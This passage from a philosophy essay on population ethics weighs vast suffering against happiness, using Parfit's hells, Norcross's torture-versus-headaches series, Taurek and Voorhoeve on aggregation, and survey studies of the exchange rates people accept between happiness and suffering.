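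Theories of rights are mainly about what people may do to one another. Knutsson draws on the idea that each person has a right not to have others expose her to risk, although strong enough reasons can override it. Exposing her is especially hard to justify if she has not consented and somebody else stands to gain. He does not rely on rights himself, but he thinks larger benefits to others are not enough to justify imposing a risk of extreme suffering. Whoever created the torment world could not appeal to any such benefits. If the world had evolved with nobody to blame, a rights theorist might have no objection to it, unless the victims have a right to be rescued by someone who can reach them.

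Contractualists ask which principles people would choose under fair conditions, or could not reasonably reject. Any inhabitant of the torment world could reject a principle that permitted somebody to create it, and nobody would have a complaint against forbidding it. But contractualism may not cover animals. Parfit notes that John Rawls, the best-known contractualist, thought it could not plausibly settle how people should treat them. If Rawls was right, a contractualist needs some other reason to object to a planet of tormented animals.

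There are still a few ways to deny that the torment world is bad. One could hold that suffering is not bad at all, or that the world serves some higher good that none of its inhabitants experiences. One could also insist on the stricter principle and compare the world only with an empty universe, or hold that outcomes are bad only from somebody's point of view, although this world is terrible from every point of view in it.

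Knutsson suggests imagining a somewhat less horrible world. The agreement that such a world is bad still holds as long as every life in it is worse than nothing. It doesn't require weighing good against bad, because the world contains nothing good. It doesn't require adding up the suffering either, since each inhabitant's life is worse than nothing when considered alone.

### Parfit's two hells

Most people would also say that the torment world gets worse as its population grows. This claim needs a further premise, which Parfit tests by imagining two possible fates for the last generation of humans. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus one day.

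Fifty years is about 18,262 days, so Hell One contains about 183,000 days of agony and Hell Two about 183 billion. Each person in Hell Two is spared less than 0.01% of what each person in Hell One endures. Judged by average suffering per person, Hell Two is better. Parfit denies that Satan would be acting less badly if he brought about Hell Two.

Philosophers widely take such cases to refute the average view. The view gives no weight to the fact that 9,999,990 more people are in agony, which is harder to accept than the surprising implications that many moral theories have. Parfit agrees that Hell Two is better in one respect, since each person's life is slightly less bad, but he finds it unbelievable that this tiny improvement could make Hell Two better overall.

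In Parfit's Hell Three, sadistic tyrants torment almost everybody, and they truthfully promise that any children their victims have will suffer slightly less. If the parents' welfare is −100 and the children's would be −99, having children raises the average. On the average view, the parents ought to have them, although the children's lives would be much worse than nothing.

An averagist can answer that anyone who had to live in one of the two hells would prefer Hell Two. This is true, and it may explain some of the view's appeal. But the person choosing assumes that she will exist whichever hell she picks, while nearly all the people in Hell Two exist only if someone picks it. Parfit compares this to choosing a rule that disadvantages women while knowing that one is a man. He does not think we can correct the bias by imagining that we might never exist, because we cannot suppose this to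 be true in the actual history of the world.

A better answer is to average over everyone who ever lives. Suppose that *N* people exist whatever happens, with an average welfare of *a*, and an event adds *n* people with a welfare of *w*. The average changes by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is very large, this is close to *n*(*w* − *a*)/*N*, so each added person counts according to how far her welfare falls below *a*. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that, if the choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected, the average view ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

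Counting earlier generations makes a great difference to how averagists compare the two hells. If 100 billion earlier humans had an average welfare of 10, and a life of agony scores −100, the ten people in Hell One lower the average by about 0.000000011, while the ten million in Hell Two lower it by about 0.011. Parfit describes his hells as the last generation in human history, so there presumably were earlier generations, and he thought averagists ought to count people at all times. An averagist who does so can say that Hell Two is about a million times worse.

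The answer works only when there are better lives in the background, and in Knutsson's world there are none. If that world contains 10³² people at −100, adding a trillion people at −99 raises the average, however slightly, and so counts as an improvement. Even where the answer gives the right verdict, its reason is odd, because how bad it is to create ten million people in agony then depends on how well strangers lived thousands of years ago. Parfit made the same complaint that, on the average view, whether it is right to have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, and he thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision.

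Thomas Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* discusses another version of the average view, which averages over the people alive at each time and then adds up those averages. This does not help with the hells, since Hell Two is just as bad on average while it lasts and ends a day earlier. It also implies, strangely, that if almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys only 900, we must kill him, although he is extremely happy by present standards.

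An averagist could also keep using the average for happy lives and add a separate principle that more people in agony always makes things worse. Parfit recommends an addition of this kind to anyone attracted to averages, and it gives the right answer about the hells. But when there is nothing but suffering, that answer comes entirely from the added principle.

### From torture to headaches

Everyone in the two hells suffers about equally badly, so we can compare the hells by counting people. It is much harder to compare a few people in torment with a vast number in mild discomfort. Suppose one person faces an hour of torture, and people across a galaxy each face an hour-long headache. Could enough headaches together be worse than the torture?

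Most people's first answer is that a world containing only suffering is no worse if it has more sufferers. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, should say it is worse. His example compares headaches with an innocent person's death, but the reasoning applies equally to torture.

He starts by asking whether any misfortune worse than a headache is also worse than any number of headaches. That can't be right, since a mildly sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, yet surely it is worse for billions of people to have headaches than for one person to sprain an ankle. Similarly, one broken ankle is worse than one sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Going up in this way, Norcross reaches mutilation and then death. For torture, the argument runs:

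1. However bad a pain is, some larger number of people suffering a slightly milder pain would be worse than one person suffering it.
2. A finite series of such small reductions leads from torture to a mild headache.
3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
4. So some number of mild headaches is worse than one person's torture.

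Suppose that torture is 100 times as intense as a mild headache and that each pain in the series is a fifth milder than the one before. Torture is then 21 steps from the headache. If ten times as many sufferers are enough to make up for each reduction, 10²¹ headaches are worse than one person's torture. The near-utopia from the first section, with its 10²⁴ headaches a year, would then be worse in that respect than a world that tortured a thousand people for an hour every year. Torture is probably far more than 100 times as bad as a headache, but that only adds steps and increases the number of headaches needed to outweigh it.

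Erik Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The argument does have one gap. Norcross says that for each misfortune short of the worst, there is a worse one that enough cases of the lesser can outweigh, but a series of such steps need not reach the worst misfortune. If a headache has a badness of 1 and torture 100, the steps might go to 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, getting ever closer to 100 without reaching it. Starting from torture and reducing the badness by a fixed proportion avoids this problem, but one then has to defend the claim that more cases can make up for every such reduction.

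Anyone who denies that claim must accept that there is a pain so severe that one person suffering it is worse than any number of people suffering a pain a fifth milder. Norcross finds this kind of view hard to believe even about death. He asks whether anyone can honestly think it worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated. People who hold a lexical threshold view have to put a break somewhere on the scale, or explain how a series of blurred steps can have the same effect.

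### Accepting the conclusion

Norcross himself accepts that enough headaches would be worse than a death. He thinks ordinary moral judgements already support this view, since people believe it is sometimes right to raise the speed limit on a highway, even though a few more people will die and most drivers will gain only a little convenience.

Norcross makes the argument with risks in a second paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we would expect about five of them to die. It also seems better for five million people to run this risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours, much as a person might accept the small risk of a fatal crash to drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people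 to have the headaches.

A person who drives to the pharmacy takes a risk for her own benefit, but the person who dies in Norcross's conclusion gains nothing and may never have been asked. Knutsson thinks this difference matters a good deal when we judge whether it is right to impose a risk. It matters less when we judge only which outcome is worse, so Norcross's argument is more convincing about outcomes than about what people may do.

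He says the conclusion seems absurd because people can't imagine very large numbers. They can picture one tortured person, but a billion headaches and a trillion headaches probably look the same to them. I think this is partly right, but it also casts doubt on the steps of the argument. Near the end of the series, one has to judge that 10²¹ headaches are worse than 10²⁰ slightly more severe ones, and nobody can picture those numbers either. A defender of that step has to rely on the general principle that enough milder pains outweigh a slightly more severe one.

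### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin, developing an example of Stuart Rachels's, draws a different lesson from the same kind of series. He accepts each step but rejects the conclusion, so he gives up transitivity, the principle that an outcome worse than B must also be worse than anything better than B.

Temkin's series compares versions of one very long life, so the comparisons don't involve different people. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, and life B contains four years of torture that is almost as bad. Life C contains eight years of something a little milder, and so on down to life Y, which contains a hangnail lasting more than 32 million years. Temkin thinks A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Y. Yet he also thinks Y is better than A.

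Norcross doubts the comparison between A and Y. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, and he suggests that people overestimate how bad the torture is because they imagine a life of normal length. That reply is less convincing when the pains belong to different people, because a tortured man's agony takes up the same share of his life even if a quadrillion strangers have headaches.

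Norcross also objects that if Temkin is right, someone could face a choice in which every option is worse than some other option. He imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, where it will kill one person, break the legs of a million people or give ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better. He can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the trolley's three cars would then separate and go down all three tracks. Some philosophers think there are situations in which every choice is wrong, but most consequentialists do not. Many people also regard transitivity as part of what "better" means.

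### Refusing to add across people

Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), rejects the first step of the series. Suppose you have a drug, and David needs all of it to survive, but five strangers need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, and he would do the same if there were fifty strangers. He cares about a death because of what it means to the person who dies, and none of the five would lose more than David would.

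Taurek argues that pain doesn't add up across people: "Suffering is not additive in this way." If many people each have a headache, no one has a migraine as a result. He thinks that if none of them could reasonably ask you to endure a great pain to spare him a small one, they can't reasonably ask it as a group either.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that people who talk about a sum of suffering don't think anyone feels the sum. Fifty headaches may be worse for me than one migraine, even though I never feel them all at once, and "more suffering" means the same thing when the headaches belong to fifty people. Parfit quotes C. S. Lewis, who claimed that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain to the universe, since no one feels the total. Parfit asks why, if a single person has to feel the sum, she shouldn't also have to feel it at a single moment. Lewis's reasoning would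 then imply that a lifetime of agony contains no more suffering than its worst instant, and even the worst pain would hardly matter if it were brief enough.

Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he would be permitted to keep it for himself, so a third party must be free to give it to him. Parfit answers that David is permitted to save *himself*, which a third party would not be doing. He also rejects the charge that counting people shows unequal concern for them, replying that each person counts for one, and "that is why more count for more".

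Taurek's view is uncomfortable when applied to the two hells. If the agony of ten million people is no worse than the agony of ten, nobody has a reason to prevent Hell Two rather than Hell One. Likewise, a torment world with 10³² inhabitants is no worse than one with a single inhabitant. Taurek would not use these words, because he declines to call an outcome worse without saying for whom. Parfit points out that if we could never call an outcome simply worse, and its being worse were the only reason to prevent it, we would have no reason to prevent even disasters that are worse for everyone.

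### Adding only comparable claims

Many people want to count David and the five without letting headaches outweigh torture. Alex Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, allows this (*How should we aggregate competing claims?*, 2014). Each person who needs help has a claim, which is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. One then adds up the claims that count and satisfies the group of claims with the greatest total strength.

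On this principle, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches never can. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and readers of a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9% gave both of these answers, and only 4.1% thought that enough cases of either condition should take priority over saving a life. The sample was far from representative, and people who care about this dispute were probably more likely to reply.

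Voorhoeve offers a test in reply to a critic who might suspect that he drew the line wherever it produced the answers he wanted. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who holds it, caring about himself as much as morality permits, could put it ahead of the stranger's. Somebody who could either cure his own paraplegia or save a stranger's life may choose the cure, but he may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also argues from a person-by-person approach that numbers should count in some conflicts and not in others.

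The more serious difficulty is that the right choice between two groups can depend on whether a third group could be helped instead. Suppose that a health service can prevent a billion cases of back pain or a thousand cases of paraplegia, and that back pain is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If a billion cases of back pain outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, the service should prevent the back pain. Now suppose that it could also choose to save one person's life. The back pain no longer counts, and if a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, the service should prevent the paraplegia. It has switched from one group to another because of an option it doesn't take. Voorhoeve defends his principle against this charge, but much of Temkin's problem remains, because back pain takes priority over paraplegia, paraplegia over death, and death over back pain.

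Voorhoeve's principle, however, is about whom to help, and one can accept it without holding that "worse than" is circular. Parfit had already suggested that the urgency of people's claims might not match the badness of outcomes. Someone could agree with Norcross that 10²¹ headaches are a worse outcome than one person's torture and still think we ought to rescue the torture victim. This is probably the most comfortable position for a person who accepts the series but can't bring herself to act on it. Consequentialists can't take this position, because they think one should always bring about the better outcome.

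### What "astronomical" assumes

In a world of 10³² people in agony, each person feels only her own pain. The word "astronomical" describes the total, which measures how bad the world is only if equally severe suffering in different lives adds up. Taurek rejects this assumption, and so does an averagist when there are no better lives in the background population. Parfit, Norcross and Voorhoeve all accept that numbers matter when the harms are equal, and Temkin's argument does not count against this.

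Many arguments about the far future need more than the claim that every additional victim makes things worse. Tarsney and Thomas describe a family of "arguments from astronomical scale", which infer that a choice matters far more because it affects far more individuals. If the first victim added 1 unit of badness, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, every victim would make things worse, but the total would never reach 2, and 10³² victims would be hardly any worse than a hundred. A small probability of a world with 10³² victims would then matter very little.

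Parfit considers the idea that additional suffering matters less and less once there is enough of it. He finds this much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, his name for the claim that some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. His reason is that an additional person's agony is just as bad however many others are already in agony. If that is right, each victim adds the same amount of badness, and the badness of a torment world is proportional to its population. One can accept this without being a utilitarian or having any view about how much happiness would make up for the agony.

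This comparison also doesn't require deciding whether many mild pains, such as headaches, can add up to more suffering than a severe one. If more beings are in the worst agony than have ever felt anything on Earth, then for any level of severity, more beings have suffered at least that badly in their world than in all of Earth's history. Adding up mild pains to outweigh severe ones is far more disputed, and the argument depends on it only if s-risks are defined broadly enough to include the headaches of a near-utopia.

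## A utopia with a hundred tortured people: how much good would outweigh the suffering?

Suppose you could create a new world. Almost everybody in it would live in a utopia, among kind and intelligent people, and would never suffer against their will. But 100 people would spend their whole lives in agony, and you could not create the utopia without them. How many happy people would there have to be for you to create this world?

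Some people will say that 101 happy people are enough, because the happy would then outnumber the tortured. Others will want ten thousand or a trillion. People who hold a lexical threshold view will say that no number is enough. This question didn't arise for the torment world because it contained nothing good to weigh against the suffering.

A person's answer depends partly on her exchange rate, which is the number of units of good she requires to outweigh one unit of bad. If a life in the utopia is as good as a life in agony is bad, someone who requires 10,000 happy people has an exchange rate of 100 to 1. A classical utilitarian has an exchange rate of 1 to 1 and would create the world with only 101 happy people. Someone may also think the world is better than no world at all but still refuse to make 100 others suffer, so her answer may depend on whether she is asked about creating the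 world or about its value.

### Comparing the exchange rate with a forecast

In the imagined case we know how many people are happy and how many are in agony, but for the real future we have only forecasts. A person's expected ratio is the number of units of good she expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. This ratio is an empirical estimate, whereas the exchange rate is a value judgement.

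Suppose she expects *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, and her exchange rate is *N*. The future's expected value to her is then *H* − *N* × *S*, which is positive only if *H*/*S* is greater than *N*. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 who expects a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering should therefore welcome the future, but someone who weighs the two equally and expects twice as much suffering as happiness should dread it.

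The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this rule to efforts to prevent extinction, which it considers worthwhile only for people who expect the ratio to be above their exchange rate. This assumes that an empty universe has zero value, which not everyone accepts.

The expected ratio of happiness to suffering can be high even if most possible futures contain more suffering than happiness. Imagine a 1% chance of a future with a million units of happiness and no suffering, and a 99% chance of a future with 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. The expected ratio is about 500 to 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the real future may be a bit like this, with most of the expected happiness coming from a few unlikely scenarios. It reports that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated a ratio of a million to one. It considers this far too high because nobody has enough evidence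 to rule out so many unforeseen ways for things to go wrong. But it agrees that the ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit above.

In the future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, if each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, the total value is 10³⁵ − *N* × 10²⁵ happy lives, where *N* is the exchange rate. This total is zero when *N* is 10¹⁰, so the outcome is good overall at any exchange rate below ten billion to one. At an exchange rate of 100, the suffering cancels only a hundred-millionth of the happiness. Anyone who calls this future bad overall would also have to refuse the utopia with 100 people in agony unless it had at least a trillion happy inhabitants.

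Even a classical utilitarian who thinks this future is very good has as much reason to prevent the 10²⁵ unhappy lives as she would if the happy beings did not exist.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares futures with vast happiness and some serious suffering to Omelas, the city in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The comparison is loose. The citizens who walk away from Omelas may be objecting to using a child to make everybody else happy. In the futures the Center describes, the happy and unhappy beings may have no connection to one another.

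Writers on s-risks also call a moral view downside-focused if, in practice, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about good things. Which label fits depends partly on facts. Suppose a woman with an exchange rate of 10 could spend a year either adding 1,000 expected units of happiness to the future or removing 50 expected units of suffering. Removing the suffering is worth 500 units of happiness to her, so she should add happiness. If she learns that she could remove 200 units of suffering, which is worth 2,000 units of happiness to her, she should switch. Her view has become downside-focused although her values haven't changed. She may still expect the future to be very good, because the label depends on what she can change and not on whether the future is good overall.

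### No agreed unit

Ruth is a classical utilitarian and Omar has a strongly suffering-focused view, but both say that 5,000 happy people would make up for the 100 in agony. Ruth thinks the agony is 50 times as intense as the happiness, and she gives equal weight to happiness and suffering of equal intensity. Omar thinks the two are equally intense but that suffering matters 50 times as much.

To tell whether Ruth or Omar is right about the intensities, we would need a way to measure happiness and suffering on one scale that doesn't already depend on how people weigh them. Knutsson and Tomasik both doubt that there is an objective unit for such a scale. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether Ruth or Omar has described the agony correctly, and it is unclear what it means to say that Omar gives suffering extra weight.

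The rule about the future still works despite this problem. If we switch to a unit of suffering 50 times smaller, the future contains 50 times as many units of suffering, so the expected ratio falls to a fiftieth. But each unit now needs only a fiftieth as much happiness to outweigh it, so the exchange rate falls by the same factor and the comparison gives the same result. Neither number means anything on its own until we specify which suffering is being compared with which happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this point about estimates of the expected ratio, and gives its own estimate assuming that extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad.

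An obvious remedy is to use the trade-offs people make within their own lives. We could call an hour of pain and an hour of pleasure equally intense if a person would be indifferent between having both and having neither. This works fairly well for a dull meeting followed by a good dinner, but badly for torture. A person in agony may beg for it to stop on terms she would have rejected the day before, and it is hard to say which judgement we should use.

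### Falling in love and being tortured

Most evidence about how much good ordinary people think would outweigh suffering comes from the nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022). Almost all of the experiments used Americans who do online tasks for small payments. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776.

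The experiment closest to our case described a world of 1,000 people. Some of them constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest constantly felt as if somebody were torturing them. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The 474 people in the final sample answered either this question or a similar one about the share of happy time within each person's life. The average answer was 75.6% for populations, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, and 75.0% for time within a life.

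Three to one is a much lower ratio than many philosophers would expect for torture, but an average of percentages is a poor guide to exchange rates. If half of a group says 50% (an exchange rate of 1 to 1) and the other half says 99% (99 to 1), the average is 74.5%, which is also about three to one. Someone who wants 99.99% of people to be happy has an exchange rate of about 10,000 to 1 but raises the average barely more than someone who says 99%.

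Participants may also have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, as Ruth would. Caviola and colleagues therefore gave 356 other people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. A level of +1 or −1 was only slightly better or worse than feeling nothing. When both the happiness and the suffering were extreme, participants on average required 72% of the population to be happy. They required 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, 62% when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, and 65% when both were mild.

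These answers differ in the direction a classical utilitarian would expect, but by far too little. If "mild" means a level of 1, a classical utilitarian would require about 99% of people to be happy when mild happiness has to make up for extreme suffering, and about 1% when extreme happiness has to make up for mild suffering. The participants' answers were 82% and 62%. Taken literally, the 82% implies that a unit of happiness counts 22 times as much as a unit of suffering, while the 62% implies that a unit of suffering counts about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness. Different people gave the two answers, so nobody contradicted themselves, but it is hard to believe that either group was multiplying intensities by numbers of people. Perhaps they wanted a comfortable majority to be happy.

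The researchers ran another experiment to try to separate Ruth's view from Omar's. They told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense, and that anybody in this world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neither good nor bad. On average, participants still wanted 62% of the population to be happy, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give suffering some extra moral weight, in addition to perceiving it as more intense.

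This is the best evidence for that conclusion, but it is not strong. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Hardly anybody has a reason to answer below 50%, so a minority with high answers is enough to raise the average.

The wording of the question may also matter. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the experiments for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions expert reviews of research, pointed out that participants had to say when a world becomes positive. If the researchers had asked when it becomes negative, people might have required 60% to be unhappy before calling it negative. In that case, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and be reluctant to judge worlds near the middle.

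### Pressing the button

People become much more demanding when they have to create the world themselves. In a pilot for the same project, 172 people imagined a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, reports in his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that the median participant wanted 100 happy people for each one who suffers. At that ratio, our utopia would need 10,000 happy people, even though "generally suffer" sounds much milder than constant agony.

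Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman with only 14 participants. Pressing the button would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give either one other person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure or ten other people a minute each. Every participant refused. When Rozin and Royzman asked how much longer the pleasure would have to last, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. When they asked how many people would have to enjoy it, all but one participant said no number would be enough.

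One explanation is that people think the outcome is good but believe they have no right to hurt one person for another's pleasure. Caviola and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but warn that other differences in wording may have contributed. Vinding suggests instead that a new, self-contained world helps people ignore how additional lives would affect the world they know. If so, the higher figure may be closer to what they really think about value. The answer format may also have mattered, since a person can easily type 1,000 into a box, whereas 99% already feels extreme.

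The future with 10³⁵ happy beings is good overall whether the rate is 3 to 1 or 100 to 1. The rate does matter for a future in which 1% of all beings are miserable and 99% are happy. That future is very good at 3 to 1 and very slightly bad at 100 to 1.

### One more person, or nine billion more

Judgements about adding people look quite different. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 participants to imagine a world of one million people with neutral lives, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant no change, the average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it. A second experiment with 369 people found the same symmetry, whether the existing world was empty or contained ten billion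 people with neutral lives.

This counts against the idea that most people accept the Asymmetry, since participants did not treat the happy person's existence as neutral. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion. Nearly 75% of his participants thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider both the chance that the child's life would be full of happiness and the chance that it would be full of suffering. Just 15% thought that the suffering alone was relevant.

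A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online summary of the experiments, doubts that participants were thinking only of the new person. People find it very hard to ignore the parents and the rest of society, who usually benefit from a happy child too. A participant may also rate adding a happy person "better" and adding an unhappy person "worse" without meaning that the two changes are the same size, so the ratings do not show how much happiness would outweigh a given amount of suffering.

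The philosopher William MacAskill cites the symmetrical result in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Vinding objects that MacAskill leaves out both the experiments in which people wanted three happy people for each unhappy one and the results for larger populations.

In that experiment, 789 people compared a smaller civilisation with one ten times as large. For one group, everybody in both civilisations was happy; for the other, everybody was unhappy. All participants then compared civilisations of people with neutral lives. They gave their answers on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

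| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |

People preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people, by contrast, grew stronger as the numbers rose. Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity.

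In the remaining experiments, people cared a good deal about average happiness. They preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 people at +40, although fewer than half realised that total happiness was the same in both cases. They also preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50.

Participants tended to think that a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 would be better if another 1,000 people existed alongside them at −90, because this improves the average. This is the judgement about Hell Two that Parfit found unbelievable. Yet when asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the average, the same participants said it was bad.

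### Newer surveys

Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none. Two recent British surveys address a related question about life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, report on a representative sample of 2,068 adults who were asked how much it is worth to raise somebody from 9 to 10 on the scale, if raising somebody else from 2 to 3 is worth 100. The median answer was 49, so the typical respondent thought it about twice as valuable to help a person near the bottom as to help one near the top. About a fifth of the sample said the questions made no sense to them at all, and those respondents gave no priority to the worse off. People who understood the questions well gave the worse off more priority than the overall result suggests.

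The other survey, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), used gambles. It described five lives, from a person who loves everything about their life to one who is ill, poor and lonely. The 300 participants chose, as policymakers, between giving everybody the same middling life and giving most people a better life but some a worse one. In gambles that didn't involve death, the median participant gave a loss about four times the weight of an equal gain, compared with 2.2 times when gambling with their own life. Some participants refused any policy that risked other people's deaths, even at odds of one in a million.

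The results depend heavily on the method. To compare the two surveys, Layard and Oparina set the value of raising a person from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising a person from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own data, but between 2 and about 12 in Cooper and colleagues' data, depending on how one combines the answers.

Neither survey measures an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. A life at 2 out of 10 may well be worth living, and the surveys include no lives worse than death. A policymaker who turns down a gamble may dislike inequality itself or fear blame. Cooper and colleagues also stress that the scale has no natural unit, so a step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as one from 8 to 9.

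Bruno Contestabile is less cautious in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (2022). He starts from polls in which people around the world place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The average is about 5.3, slightly above the midpoint. Drawing on the American experiments, he gives double weight to scores below 5, which makes the balance negative. He concludes that suffering predominates in the world, but calls the result provisional.

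The calculation depends on treating 5 as the point where a life is neither good nor bad, though the poll doesn't define the midpoint. Doubling the low scores is also questionable. Contestabile thinks the experiments show that people experience suffering more strongly than happiness, not that they give it more moral weight. If so, people's ratings of their own lives may already reflect how strongly they suffer, and doubling the scores would count this twice. If the extra weight is instead a moral judgement, his result depends on that judgement, which a classical utilitarian can reject without disputing the polls.

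### What the answers can prove

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Vinding uses the experiment on larger populations to argue that most people would rather prevent a vast miserable population than create a vast happy one. He expects the difference to be even greater for populations of trillions, and thinks that governments that represented their citizens' values would prioritize preventing the worst outcomes. He acknowledges that nobody has asked people about astronomical populations, and he does not say that a priority is right because it is popular.

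The ratings for neutral lives make his extrapolation doubtful. Participants also rated larger populations of neutral people lower, and the drop was almost as big as it was for happy people. This looks like a general dislike of enormous civilisations. The researchers had told participants that there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, but some still mentioned crowding in their comments.

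We can make a rough correction by subtracting the neutral ratings from the others. The preference for fewer unhappy people then falls from 1.61 points for the smallest civilisations to 1.16 for the largest, and the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 to 0.23. People still care more about the number of unhappy people than about the number of happy ones, as Caviola and colleagues also found when they controlled for the neutral ratings. But the aversion to misery no longer grows with the size of the civilisation, so we can't extrapolate such growth to a galaxy.

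Norcross's point that people can't picture very large numbers applies to these answers too. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If participants can't grasp the difference between one billion and ten billion happy people, their indifference is weak evidence that the extra nine billion lives have no value. The same limitation should make them underrate nine billion extra miserable lives, so correcting for it would not obviously favour either side.

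Vinding mentions two other surveys. In a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, roughly a third of the 14,866 respondents chose minimising suffering as the most important aim for a future civilisation. It was the most popular aim, but most people chose a different one, and the results don't show how much happiness people would give up to reduce suffering. In a survey of 99 people by Tomasik, about 45% said they would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of additional happy years. This comes closer to measuring the trade-off, but it concerns the respondents' own lives, and few of them are likely to have experienced such suffering.

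Psychologists have found that bad events affect people more than good ones in many areas of life, a pattern they call negativity bias. Natural selection may be responsible, since missing a predator is usually worse for an animal than missing a meal. A classical utilitarian can argue that this bias makes people give suffering too much weight. But natural selection could also have made the worst human pains more intense than the greatest human pleasures. In that case, people who want three happy lives for each tortured one may be judging the intensity of those experiences correctly and giving equal weight to equally intense pain and pleasure. We could also learn little from their answers about digital minds if engineers could give those minds pleasures as intense as any pain.

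The Unjournal's second evaluator, who is anonymous, had a more basic objection. According to Reinstein's summary, this evaluator thinks the experiments push people into a utilitarian way of thinking that many may not share, and then treat their answers as considered moral views. The evaluator also rejects statements such as "people believe" that suffering counts one and a half times as much, because an average of conflicting views may not be anyone's view. *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) still finds the data valuable as evidence that ordinary people resist treating the welfare of populations as arithmetic.

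Even a perfect survey would only show what people think. If almost everyone had an exchange rate of 3, a person with a rate of 1 or 1,000 would learn that her view was unusual, and she might wonder what the others had noticed. But philosophers often appeal to intuitions about imagined cases, and it would be odd to count theirs as evidence and ignore everyone else's. A survey can at least show that an intuition a philosopher calls obvious is rare outside philosophy departments.

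Anyone who uses these surveys as moral evidence also has to decide how to treat the answers of people who would add 1,000 lives at −90 to improve an average. Caviola and colleagues suggest discounting intuitions that come from unreliable ways of thinking. They found that participants told to reflect carefully paid somewhat less attention to averages, which is a reason to trust the judgements about averages less. It is much harder to show that negativity bias makes people's exchange rates too high, because we would first need to know how bad suffering is compared with happiness.

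## One tortured life and any number of happy ones: Mogensen's argument

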